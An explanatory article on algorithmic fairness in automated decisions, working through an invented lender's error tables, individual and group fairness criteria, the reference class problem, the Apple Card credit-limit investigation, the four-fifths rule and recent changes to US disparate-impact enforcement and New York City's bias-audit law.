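# AI fairness: individual and group criteria, and how decisions and decision processes are assessed

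## Automated decisions and the terms used to judge them

AI fairness is the study of whether systems that make or inform decisions about people treat them fairly, and how to assess this. Most of the decisions are familiar, such as whether a bank grants a loan or a judge releases a defendant before trial. People used statistical prediction in such decisions long before anyone called it AI. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) dates the prediction of reoffending to the 1920s. *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat, 2019) describes how companies search the records of thousands of people for patterns associated with unpaid loans, then use those patterns to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. This has become the dominant way of making loan decisions in the United States.

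"Fairness" has its ordinary meaning in this field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the term "algorithmic fairness" covers debates about when the use of an algorithm is fair in that sense, and since people disagree about ordinary fairness, they disagree here too. Most of the literature concerns algorithms that help allocate benefits and burdens, like loans and bail, rather than ones that translate text or unlock phones.

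### From data to a score

A lender wants to know something it cannot observe on the day it decides: will this applicant repay? What it has is a file of past borrowers, with their incomes, debts and missed payments, and a note of whether each one repaid. A learning algorithm searches the file for patterns that link the details to the outcome. The result is a model, which takes a new applicant's details and returns a score. In the simplest case the score estimates the probability of repayment. Write X for the details and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and Y = 0 if not. The ideal score is then

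r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the share of repayers among all people with details x. A real model only approximates this. As the textbook chapter *Classification*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, explains, once there are many details per person, some combinations never turn up in the data at all.

A score of 0.7 means that about seven in ten of the people with that score would repay. The score can therefore be accurate even if a particular applicant defaults. This differs from a phone's face recognition, where each result is either right or wrong about the person holding the phone.

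### From a score to a decision

The lender still has to turn the prediction into a decision, usually by approving everyone above a cut-off. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) gives the example of a loan for everyone with an estimated repayment probability above 80%. The model and cut-off together form a decision rule, which *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) defines as a mapping from a person's observable features to a decision.

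A cut-off like 80% depends on how much the lender gains or loses on each loan. Suppose the lender earns $100 on each loan that is repaid and loses $400 on each default. Approving an applicant with repayment probability p then earns 100p − 400(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. If the lender lost only $100 on each default, the cut-off would be 0.5. *Classification* shows more generally that, whatever losses a decision maker assigns to the possible outcomes, the rule with the lowest expected loss is generally a threshold on r(x).

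Sometimes nobody chooses the cut-off. In an example from Princeton University lecture slides, an agency with 20 housing vouchers ranks people by score and gives vouchers to the top 20. The cut-off is then the twentieth person's score.

The loan calculation includes only the lender's costs, not what an applicant loses by being refused. *A Justice-Based Framework* concludes from this that decision makers who also care about fairness will usually have to depart from the rule that best serves their own goal.

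### Two kinds of error, and an invented lender

Any rule based on an imperfect score makes two kinds of mistake. The lender can approve someone who then defaults, which is a false positive, or refuse someone who would have repaid, which is a false negative. Raising the cut-off reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B. The groups differ in a protected attribute, a trait such as race or sex that is legally or morally suspect as a basis for unequal treatment.

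| Group A | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Refused | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

| Group B | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Refused | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Four rates describe most of what matters in these tables. Write D = 1 for an approval.

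- The base rate, P(Y = 1), is the share of a group that has the outcome the model predicts, here repayment. It is 500 out of 1,000 in group A, or 50%, and 200 out of 1,000 in group B, or 20%.
- The selection rate, P(D = 1), is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. It is also 50% in group A and 20% in group B, though nothing guarantees that the two rates coincide.
- The true positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of those who would repay whom the lender approves: 400 out of 500 in group A and 160 out of 200 in group B, so 80% in both.
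- The false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of those who would not repay whom the lender approves anyway: 100 out of 500 in group A, or 20%, and 40 out of 800 in group B, or 5%.

The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people who would not repay. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry mistakenly divides by the number of people the algorithm predicts to have the trait. In group B, that calculation gives 40 out of 200, or 20%, which is the share of approved applicants who default. This is a useful figure, but it is not the false positive rate. Standard group measures such as demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity each require the groups to match on one or more rates of this kind, so using the wrong denominator can change whether an algorithm is judged fair.

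High accuracy is easy to achieve when most people in a group share one outcome. The lender is right about 800 people in group A and 920 in group B, so it is more accurate for group B. But a lender that refused everyone in group B without reading a single application would still be right 800 times out of 1,000, which matches the real rule's accuracy in group A.

A real lender could not fill in these tables, because it sees whether approved applicants repay or default but never learns what refused applicants would have done. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, point out that credit models are often trained only on accepted applicants, and that lenders then apply them to all applicants. Of the four rates, a lender can calculate only the selection rate directly from its own records. The other three depend on the refused row, which the lender would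 have to estimate.

The tables also treat "would repay" as a fixed fact about each person. *Classification* identifies this as a major assumption, which fails whenever acting on a prediction changes the outcome. For example, a school might help a student it expects to drop out, and the student stays as a result. A high interest rate could plausibly cause a borrower to default who would otherwise have repaid.

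### What "positive" means

For the lender, a positive is a person who would repay, and a positive decision is a loan. In criminal justice, a positive is usually the unwanted outcome, such as reoffending. COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, flags people as high risk, and its error rates for Black and white defendants set off a long dispute. Narayanan (2025) explains in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that a false positive here is a defendant who is flagged but does not reoffend. A false positive therefore means that a loan applicant gets the loan, but it can mean that a defendant is jailed until trial.

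Which outcome counts as positive is a convention, and it varies within a single field. Course notes from Carnegie Mellon University set Y = 1 for the bad outcome and list loan default and rearrest as examples. If the invented lender's data are coded that way, its false positives are the people it refused who would have repaid: 100 out of 500 in group A and 40 out of 200 in group B, or 20% in each. Under the original coding, the false positive rates were 20% in group A and 5% in group B. Two auditors could therefore study the same 2,000 decisions, and one could truthfully report that the false positive rates are equal while the other truthfully reports that the rate is four times as high in group A. Readers need to know which outcome a fairness report counts as positive to interpret its error rates.

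Even with the coding settled, whether an error harms someone depends on its consequences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, COMPAS scores decide who receives helpful services instead of who stays in jail. An excess of false positives among Black defendants looks unfair to them when the result is jail, but not when it is help. Wilms and Heitz add that the same decision can help one person and harm another. For example, a treatment with severe side effects benefits patients who have the disease and injures those who do not. Loans are partly like this, since a borrower who cannot repay ends up with a debt and a damaged credit record. Still, most applicants seem to want approval, so the invented lender's approvals count as favourable decisions.

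### Predictions and decisions

Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) argue in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* that the decision system as a whole should be called fair or unfair, although much of the technical literature speaks of "fair predictions". Their reason is that a prediction affects people only when someone acts on it. On their account, discrimination arises when judges use COMPAS scores to make decisions, not from COMPAS by itself. A loan decision depends on the interest rate and the bank's business strategy as well as the repayment probability, and the people who build the model often work in a different department or company from the people who use it.

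The invented lender's false positive rates depend on its cut-off as well as its model. With the same model, the rate would be 100% in both groups if the lender lowered the cut-off until everyone got a loan, and 0% in both if it raised the cut-off until nobody did. The actual cut-off lies between these extremes and gives rates of 20% and 5%. Atif and Giudici say that fairness measures that rely on a cut-off assess the model together with one particular decision rule, so a change in how much risk the lender accepts can alter the result while the scores stay the same.

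*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) goes further in separating predictions from the decisions based on them. It argues that justice comes from choosing the right rule for distributing a good, and that predictions should give this rule accurate information. On this view, forcing predictions to be equal across groups is irrelevant to justice.

Scores can also be open to criticism. Atif and Giudici observe that a credit score can affect pricing, ranking and the choice of applications for closer review before anyone makes a final decision, and that a model's worst errors may fall mostly on one group even where approval rates look alike. This does not refute Scantamburlo and colleagues, since pricing and review are also uses of a prediction, but it does mean that the decisions worth examining can start well before the final approval or refusal.

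### Two kinds of complaint

The lender refused 40 people in group B who would have repaid. A distinction the philosopher Joel Feinberg drew in 1974 helps identify what each of them could complain about. Justice, he wrote, "consists in giving a person his due", but sometimes we can work out what a person is due without looking at anyone else, and sometimes only by comparing that person with others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* illustrates this with a pie. To know how large a slice John should get, we must know who else has a claim, but if someone has already promised him the whole pie, we need to know only about that promise.

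The refused applicant could complain comparatively that the lender approved someone in group A with the same income and record. She could also complain non-comparatively that she was a good risk and should have had the loan, whatever happened to anyone else.

A decision can satisfy one of these standards and fail the other. If a lender refused all 2,000 applicants, nobody would have a comparative complaint, yet 700 people who would have repaid would be denied loans. The two standards can also conflict. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on justice, several candidates deserve an academic honour about equally, but there are too few honours for all of them. Honouring only some wrongs the rest by comparison, while honouring none gives every candidate less than they deserve.

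Some researchers would reserve the word "fairness" for comparative judgments. *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) describes a student whom a university rejects and who later graduates with distinction elsewhere. The later success suggests that the university made a mistake, but the student could better show unfairness by pointing to a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades. Accordingly, under the paper's formal definition, a rule applied to only one kind of applicant always counts as fair. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) instead measures unfairness as the probability that the actual decision differs from the one the person deserved, which is close to a non-comparative complaint in mathematical form. Nobody observes the deserved decision, so the measure rests on an assumption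 about how to infer it.

This is partly a dispute about a word, and little depends on how it is settled. More importantly, comparisons can miss a serious wrong. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that the investigation of COMPAS had found no racial disparity. Would it then be just to jail people for crimes they have not committed, based on a forecast? Comparing error rates between groups cannot answer that question.

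Non-comparative complaints also have a weakness, because a score gives only a probability. If the refused applicant scored 0.7, the lender can reply that three in ten people like her default, and that it could not tell her apart from those who do. She cannot reasonably demand a perfect forecast, but she might still demand that the lender use accurate and relevant information about her and hear her out if the information is wrong. These demands are about how the lender reached its decision.

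These points suggest an order for assessing the lender. The assessor first decides whether to judge one refusal, the rule, or everything around the rule, and then compares how groups A and B fare. If the measures of that comparison disagree, the assessor has to choose one and give a moral reason for the choice. Next, the assessor turns to individuals and checks whether similar applicants get similar answers, whether that aim conflicts with fairness between groups, and whether an applicant's answer would have been different had he or she belonged to the other group. The assessor then examines how the lender reaches its decisions and traces all the choices made before and after them. Finally, the assessor asks the applicants whether they find the lender fair and whether it has earned their trust.

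## Deciding what to judge: one decision, a rule or a whole process

Suppose one of the 40 people in group B whom the invented lender wrongly refused complains about her refusal. An assessor could examine that refusal alone, the decision rule that led to it, or the whole decision process, including the data, staff and appeals. The choice matters because each requires different evidence, and a rule that passes every test can still have produced a bad decision about her.

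### Whether a single decision can be unfair

Ben-David and colleagues treat fairness as comparative, so in their view a decision considered alone can be mistaken but not unfair. That is why their example of a rejected university applicant includes a friend with lower grades.

The paper's main contribution is to define what counts as proof of unfairness. A fairness notion has "k-finite evidence" if every breach of it can be demonstrated with at most k people. More exactly, whenever a rule is unfair under the notion, there must be a set K of at most k people such that any other rule making the same decisions about K is also unfair, in any population that includes K. The set needs at least two members, since one person offers no comparison. For the rejected applicant, K is the applicant and the friend, and how the university treated the thousands of other applicants makes no difference.

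The best-known individual notion of fairness is that similar people should receive similar decisions, and two people are enough to show a breach of it. Other notions need a few more. Ben-David and colleagues suggest one that requires a lender to approve any applicant who falls between approved applicants. If the lender looks only at income and length of credit history, showing a breach takes at most four people: three approved applicants who form a triangle on a chart of the two measures, and a refused applicant inside it. With d measures, it takes at most d + 2 people.

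Group measures offer no such proof. The invented lender approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B, which breaches demographic parity. If 600 more people from group B apply and the lender approves them all, it will have approved 800 of 1,600, or 50%. The breach is then gone, although none of the original 2,000 decisions has changed. So the refused applicant cannot use the selection rates to prove that her own refusal was unfair. Measures that compare error rates do not help her either, because she could show at most that the lender misjudged her, and that complaint involves no comparison.

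Group measures remain just as important, because this point concerns what an individual can prove. No two loan files are quite alike, so a lender can nearly always find some difference to explain away a pair of decisions, but the same gap across 2,000 applicants is much harder to explain away.

Ben-David and colleagues also want the evidence to identify who was mistreated. The original similarity condition does not identify this person, because any difference in treatment between similar people violates it, regardless of who was treated worse. Someone bringing a lawsuit or an appeal has to show that they were the one harmed.

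Even with that addition, comparison can give odd results. Suppose 100 applicants are alike in every relevant way and the lender approves just one. Each of the other 99 can point to the approved applicant, so 99% of the applicants have a valid complaint. But the lender can remove all 99 complaints by refusing the approved applicant too. The rule then counts as fair, although nobody is better off and one person has lost a loan. Ben-David and colleagues use this case to show that two ways of scoring unfairness can give very different results. Counting the people with a complaint gives 99 out of 100, while counting the decisions that would have to change gives 1 out of 100. I think the case also shows a drawback of their starting point.

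If the 99 were good risks, they still have a grievance after the hundredth refusal, and a purely comparative notion of fairness cannot account for it.

### Wrongs that need no comparison

On the opposing view, a lender can wrong an applicant regardless of how it treats anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two such complaints about accuracy. An applicant may object that the algorithm is not accurate enough to use on anyone, or that a generally accurate algorithm misjudged her. American constitutional law has a similar division. Courts largely use the equal protection clause to ask whether a person fared as well as others, and the due process clause to ask whether she received the treatment she was owed.

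The encyclopedia's example of a groundless decision is a bank whose training data happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted. The algorithm learns the pattern, and a new Jamila, who is a good risk, is refused a loan because of her name. She could in fact make a comparative complaint by finding an applicant with the same file and a different name. But if a corrupted data file led a lender to refuse everybody, applicants could make only the non-comparative complaint.

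Not everyone thinks a decision is wrong just because it is groundless. According to the encyclopedia, Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision becomes a moral concern when it helps shut someone out of an opportunity altogether, as when every lender's algorithm has the same flaw. On either view, an assessor who looks only for unequal treatment will miss the corrupted file.

### What a score of 0.7 means for one person

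A complaint that one person's score was inaccurate is also hard to prove. If the refused applicant scored 0.7, neither repaying a loan from another lender nor defaulting on it would show that the score was wrong. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) quotes a 1942 passage in which the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to inferring one person's chances from a group's rate. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he wrote, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport believed that each person was certain to reoffend or certain not to, and that someone who knew all the causes could tell which.

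Even someone who rejects Allport's determinism must decide which group to use. Of the lender's 2,000 applicants, 35% would repay, but only 20% of those in group B would. Suppose the refused applicant is also a nurse, and that 60% of the nurses who apply would repay. Her chance is then 20% as a member of group B and 60% as a nurse. The lender could look only at nurses in group B, but there may be just three of them, too few for a reliable estimate. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this the problem of the reference class. It arises in any business that prices risk. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of an insurer that asks only for a client's age, which will calculate a different risk from one that classes the same client as a man.

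The statistician Philip Dawid gives a fuller treatment in *On Individual Risk* (2014). To estimate the risk that a student, Karl, will fail his statistics exam, we could use the share of his other exams that he fails or the share of other students who fail statistics. Both are reasonable, but they will usually differ, and each leaves out what the other takes into account. Adding more detail does not clearly help. To estimate the risk that a man, Sam, will die within a year, we could match him with people of the same age, sex and smoking habits, then also by how much they exercise, and so on. The group comes to resemble Sam more closely, but it also shrinks until only Sam is left, and nothing guarantees that the death rate stabilizes before then.

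Philosophers disagree about how serious the reference class problem is. Some had treated it as a defect of theories that define probability as a frequency, but Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of the other main theories face it as well. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) replies that it "is not actually a problem". If a probability is a model's prediction, two models can give the same applicant different probabilities without either failing to match a hidden true probability. That removes the paradox, but the applicant still wants to know why the lender used the model that led to her refusal.

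Dawid concludes that there is no definitive risk for a single person, but that we can test forecasts over many people. If it rains every other day and a forecaster always announces a 50% chance of rain, the forecasts are right on average but useless on any given day. We can expose this by checking only the odd-numbered days, when it rains either always or never. Dawid's standard is that forecasts should match the actual frequency in every subset that one can pick out using the forecaster's information. If two forecasters with the same information both meet this standard, their forecasts must get closer together as cases accumulate. But one could change the forecasts for any finite number of people without failing the test, so it cannot determine the right forecast for any one person.

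The standard also depends on what information the forecaster has. One lender might score applicants from a short form, and another from fuller records. Among applicants the first lender scores at 0.7, the second might score half at 0.9 and the other half at 0.5, and both lenders could be perfectly calibrated.

In a common defence of scoring, a lender says that its scores mean the same thing for everyone, because 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay in both group A and group B. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, answers that real people belong to many groups at once. If 90% of nurses who score 0.7 repay, an applicant's score of 0.7 means something different once we think of her as a nurse. Only a perfect predictor's scores could mean the same thing for every group, since we could always define a group as the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong.

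The uncertainty about individuals can be very large. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025), Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. The models used the same six facts about each patient but differed in method, in how they handled the data and in which of three hospitals the training data represented. They performed well across the patients overall. But for a single patient, the middle 95% of the estimates spanned 0.39 on average, on a 0-to-1 scale, and for one patient they spanned 0.99. These models had training sets of 10,000 patients, which the researchers generated from a smaller set of real ones. When only the random choice of training patients varied, the average span was 0.04, so more data would not have removed most of the disagreement.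 Barreñada and colleagues still think that doctors may use such models, because a model can improve results across a population without giving a trustworthy figure for each patient.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, accept that the problem has no solution for one person, but are more optimistic about models that make many predictions. Suppose two models disagree about 200 applicants, with the first giving them an average score of 0.8 and the second 0.6. The lender can wait and see how many repay. If 120 do, the first model is off by 20 points for this group, and the lender can correct it. Whatever the result, at least one model will be off by 10 points or more. Each correction reduces the model's overall error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. In Roth and Tolbert's example, it takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 records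 to bring two fairly accurate models within five points of each other for 95% of people.

The method needs outcomes for the people in dispute, which a lender lacks for anyone it refused. It also does little for the refused applicant, who still cannot prove that 0.7 was the wrong number for her. She can argue that the lender left out something relevant or recorded it wrongly. Dawid suggests this kind of appeal for cases where the law fixes which facts a risk assessment may use.

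### The Apple Card complaints

A 2019 dispute over credit limits illustrates these distinctions. Apple had launched a credit card that August, and the bank Goldman Sachs made the credit decisions. On November 7, a technology entrepreneur began complaining on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), he said they filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where the law treats most of what a couple acquires as belonging to both. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that he had received ten times his wife's limit. "We have no separate bank or credit card accounts or any separate assets," he wrote, in a post quoted by PaymentsJournal.

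Each couple provided the two people and two decisions that Ben-David and colleagues ask for, but proof depended on the spouses being similar in the relevant way. The husbands compared household finances, while the bank assessed each person's own credit history. The regulator looked at couples who had complained and found that the spouses typically had different credit scores. In some cases only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one.

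The regulator also tested the rule. It used regression to analyze the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints. Regression is a statistical method for comparing outcomes while holding other recorded facts equal. The regulator looked for disparate treatment, which is the intentional use of a trait such as sex, and disparate impact, where a neutral policy produces unequal results. It found neither form of unlawful discrimination, and women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

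This is good evidence against a general penalty for being a woman, and two couples' cases could not have provided it. But the published report gives no regression estimates, so readers cannot tell how large a gap the analysis could have missed. An average also cannot rule out discrimination in individual decisions. The first couple was evidently not in the data, since New York is not a community property state. The regulator asked the bank to explain each decision behind the individual complaints it received. The bank cited factors such as income, debt and missed payments. The regulator found that these factors were lawful and that the decisions were consistent with the bank's policy.

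It is harder to decide which facts to hold equal. If mortgages are more often in the husband's name, wives will tend to have thinner credit files and lower credit limits. A regression that compares them with men whose files are equally thin may then find no difference in limits. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, use 1973 admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, to show how much such choices matter. The university accepted 44% of men and 35% of women overall, yet in most of the departments they show, it accepted women at a higher rate. More women had applied to the departments that were hardest to get into. Comparing within departments tests how each department chose among its applicants, but it cannot explain why so many women faced lower odds of admission. The New York regulator acknowledged a similar limit, noting that lawful measures such as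 income and credit history often reflect past discrimination.

The regulator's clearest criticisms concerned the process. The bank made customers wait six months before they could appeal their limits, and federal law required it to explain refusals but not low limits. Apple Card did not let customers add a spouse as an authorised user, so couples who were used to sharing a card had to apply separately. Pressure to launch on time made matters worse. After the public complaints, the bank reviewed both women's files, raised their limits to match their husbands' within days, and dropped the waiting period. Bad publicity is enough to explain the increases, so they do not prove that sex affected the original limits, but they do show that the bank could have reviewed limits quickly all along. Raising the women's limits was also better than making each couple equal by cutting the husband's.

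| What the assessor judges | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | Did the lender have accurate facts and a good reason? | The person's file, the lender's explanation and its written policy |
| One decision | Did a similar person get a better result? | At least one other person's file and decision, and an argument that the two are similar in the ways that matter |
| A rule | Do groups fare differently? | Decisions and group membership for many applicants, and a reason for the facts held equal |
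| A rule | Are the scores right on average? | Outcomes for many people, including enough in each group of interest |
| A process | Should the lender be using these facts at all? | How the lender chose its goal and data, and how the differences between applicants arose |
| A process | Can people find out the reasons and correct mistakes? | The explanations people receive, the rules for appeals, and how often and how quickly appeals succeed |

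## Measuring how groups fare

To judge the lender's rule rather than a single refusal, an assessor compares what happened to the 1,000 applicants in group A and the 1,000 in group B. Researchers have proposed many ways to make this comparison. Buyl and De Bie mention a 2018 survey that lists 20 definitions of fairness for yes-or-no predictions alone. The most common definitions belong to three families, which *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) calls independence, separation and sufficiency.

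### The three families

G is a person's group. As before, D = 1 means an approval and Y = 1 means the person would repay. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

Independence requires D ⊥ G, so that a person's group tells us nothing about whether the lender approved them. For yes-or-no decisions this is demographic parity:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).

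The lender fails, with selection rates of 50% and 20%. Checking this takes no information about who would repay.

Separation requires D ⊥ G | Y. Among people with the same true outcome, the decision must not depend on group. This gives equalised odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates:

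P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

The lender satisfies equal opportunity because it approves 80% of the good risks in both groups. It fails equalised odds because it approves 20% of the bad risks in group A but only 5% of those in group B.

Sufficiency turns the condition around and requires Y ⊥ G | D. Among people who received the same decision, the outcome must not depend on group. Most people check only the approved applicants, which gives predictive parity:

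P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B).

Here the lender passes, since 400 of 500 approved applicants repay in group A and 160 of 200 in group B, or 80% in both. The full condition covers refused applicants too, and there the lender fails. Of the people it refused, 20% in group A would have repaid, against 5% in group B. (The formula for predictive parity in Benítez-Peña and colleagues' review is a misprint that repeats equal opportunity. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, give the correct one.)

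| Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants approved | 50% | 20% | No |
| Equal opportunity | Share approved among those who would repay | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Equalised odds | The same, and also the share approved among those who would not repay | 80% and 20% | 80% and 5% | No |
| Predictive parity | Share who repay among those approved | 80% | 80% | Yes |
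| Full sufficiency | The same, and also the share who would repay among those refused | 80% and 20% | 80% and 5% | No |

No rule could pass every row, because the two groups have different base rates.

Calibration within groups applies the idea of sufficiency to scores instead of decisions. For every score r, the share of people with that score who repay must be r in both groups. Suppose the lender's model gives all 1,300 refused applicants a score of 0.11. The score is accurate for the applicants as a whole, since 140 of them, or 11%, would repay. But it is too low for group A, where 20% would repay, and too high for group B, where 5% would, so the assessor has to check each group separately to find the error.

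A model can pass this check and still be poor. A lender could give everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.2. Both scores could be perfectly calibrated even though the lender ignored everything about its applicants except their group. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would approve all of group A and none of group B.

### The four-fifths rule

Real rates are almost never exactly equal, so an assessor has to decide how large a gap matters. Bian and You write demographic parity as a difference that must stay below some small number. For the lender, the difference is 30 percentage points. American employment law has traditionally used the impact ratio instead, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

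0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40.

Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the lender were an employer choosing staff, its ratio would be far below 0.80, and it would have to select 400 people from group B instead of 200 to reach that threshold. Companies have also adopted the threshold. The hiring company pymetrics, for instance, built its screening models to meet it.

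When most people are selected, the ratio of two groups' selection rates can be close to 1 even if their rejection rates differ greatly. If an employer accepts 99% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.91, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the employer rejects people in the second group ten times as often.

The guidelines pair the ratio with a test of statistical significance because the ratio doesn't reflect how many people applied. If the lender chose 700 of its 2,000 applicants at random, the gap in selection rates would typically be about 2 points. The actual gap of 30 points is about 14 standard deviations, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Courts have commonly looked for a gap of more than two or three standard deviations, following Supreme Court decisions in 1977. If only ten people from each group had applied, and the lender had approved five from one and two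 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.40, but approving seven applicants at random would produce a gap at least that large 35% of the time.

A significance test can also reveal a disparity when the ratio looks acceptable. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 45%, the ratio is 0.90, but the gap is seven standard deviations. Under the guidelines, a difference this small can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. Deciding whether five percentage points matter in practice requires judgment beyond the significance test.

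An employer does not break the law merely by having a ratio below 0.80. Once a plaintiff shows that a selection procedure has a disparate impact, the employer must prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity (National Law Review, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, 2026).

### Disparate-impact enforcement since April 2025

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, then decided to stop its disparate-impact investigations. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate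 Impact*, the commission's only Democratic appointee objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

The main change for lenders came when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau eliminated the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation had referred to the test since 1977 (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, 2026). The rule eliminating it took effect on July 21, 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). Two advocacy groups and two companies had sued in May to overturn the rule (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

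Other agencies moved in the same direction. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of disparate-impact law, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. The Education Department dropped its own disparate-impact standard in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases. On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, which include the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026).

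Congress has not changed the law, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still allows disparate-impact claims in employment. Crowell & Moring notes that the Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring cases, and National Law Review reports that some states are expanding their own requirements. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.40 could therefore still face a case, though it has less reason to worry about a federal investigation. A lender's position is less certain, because the bureau now interprets the credit act as having no effects test.

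### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor check the automated tools they use for hiring or promotion for bias, and to publish a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

If the tool selects candidates, the auditor computes each group's impact ratio from its selection rate. If the tool scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group scoring above the overall median. The city's rules require separate ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the combinations of the two. For a tool with the invented lender's results, the auditor would publish impact ratios of 1.00 for group A and 0.40 for group B.

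The employer could then keep using the tool, since the law sets no minimum ratio. The audit also leaves out error rates, age and disability, which is why *Null Compliance* calls it a disparate-impact study instead. If half of each group scores above the median, the published ratio is 1.00, but an employer that interviews only the top 5% might still see candidates from just one group.

Reviews of the law have found little compliance and weak enforcement. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers have wide discretion over whether their tools fall under the law, so an outsider cannot tell whether the other 373 broke it or were exempt.

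In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller audited the agency that enforces New York City's AI hiring law and judged its work "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the agency had missed. The agency had found one. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

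### Gaps that pooling creates or hides

Even a correct calculation can mislead if it combines decisions that the assessor should examine separately. In 1973, Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, largely because women tended to apply to more selective departments. Buyl and De Bie recalculate the average admission rates with each department weighted by its total number of applicants. This gives men and women the same mix of departments, and women then have the higher average rate.

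The lender's gap could arise in the same way. Suppose it offers car loans, which it approves 60% of the time, and business loans, which it approves 10% of the time:

| | Group A: approved / applied | Group B: approved / applied |
|---|---|---|
| Car loans | 480 / 800 (60%) | 120 / 200 (60%) |
| Business loans | 20 / 200 (10%) | 80 / 800 (10%) |
| All loans | 500 / 1,000 (50%) | 200 / 1,000 (20%) |

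The impact ratio is 0.40 overall but 1.00 for each kind of loan.

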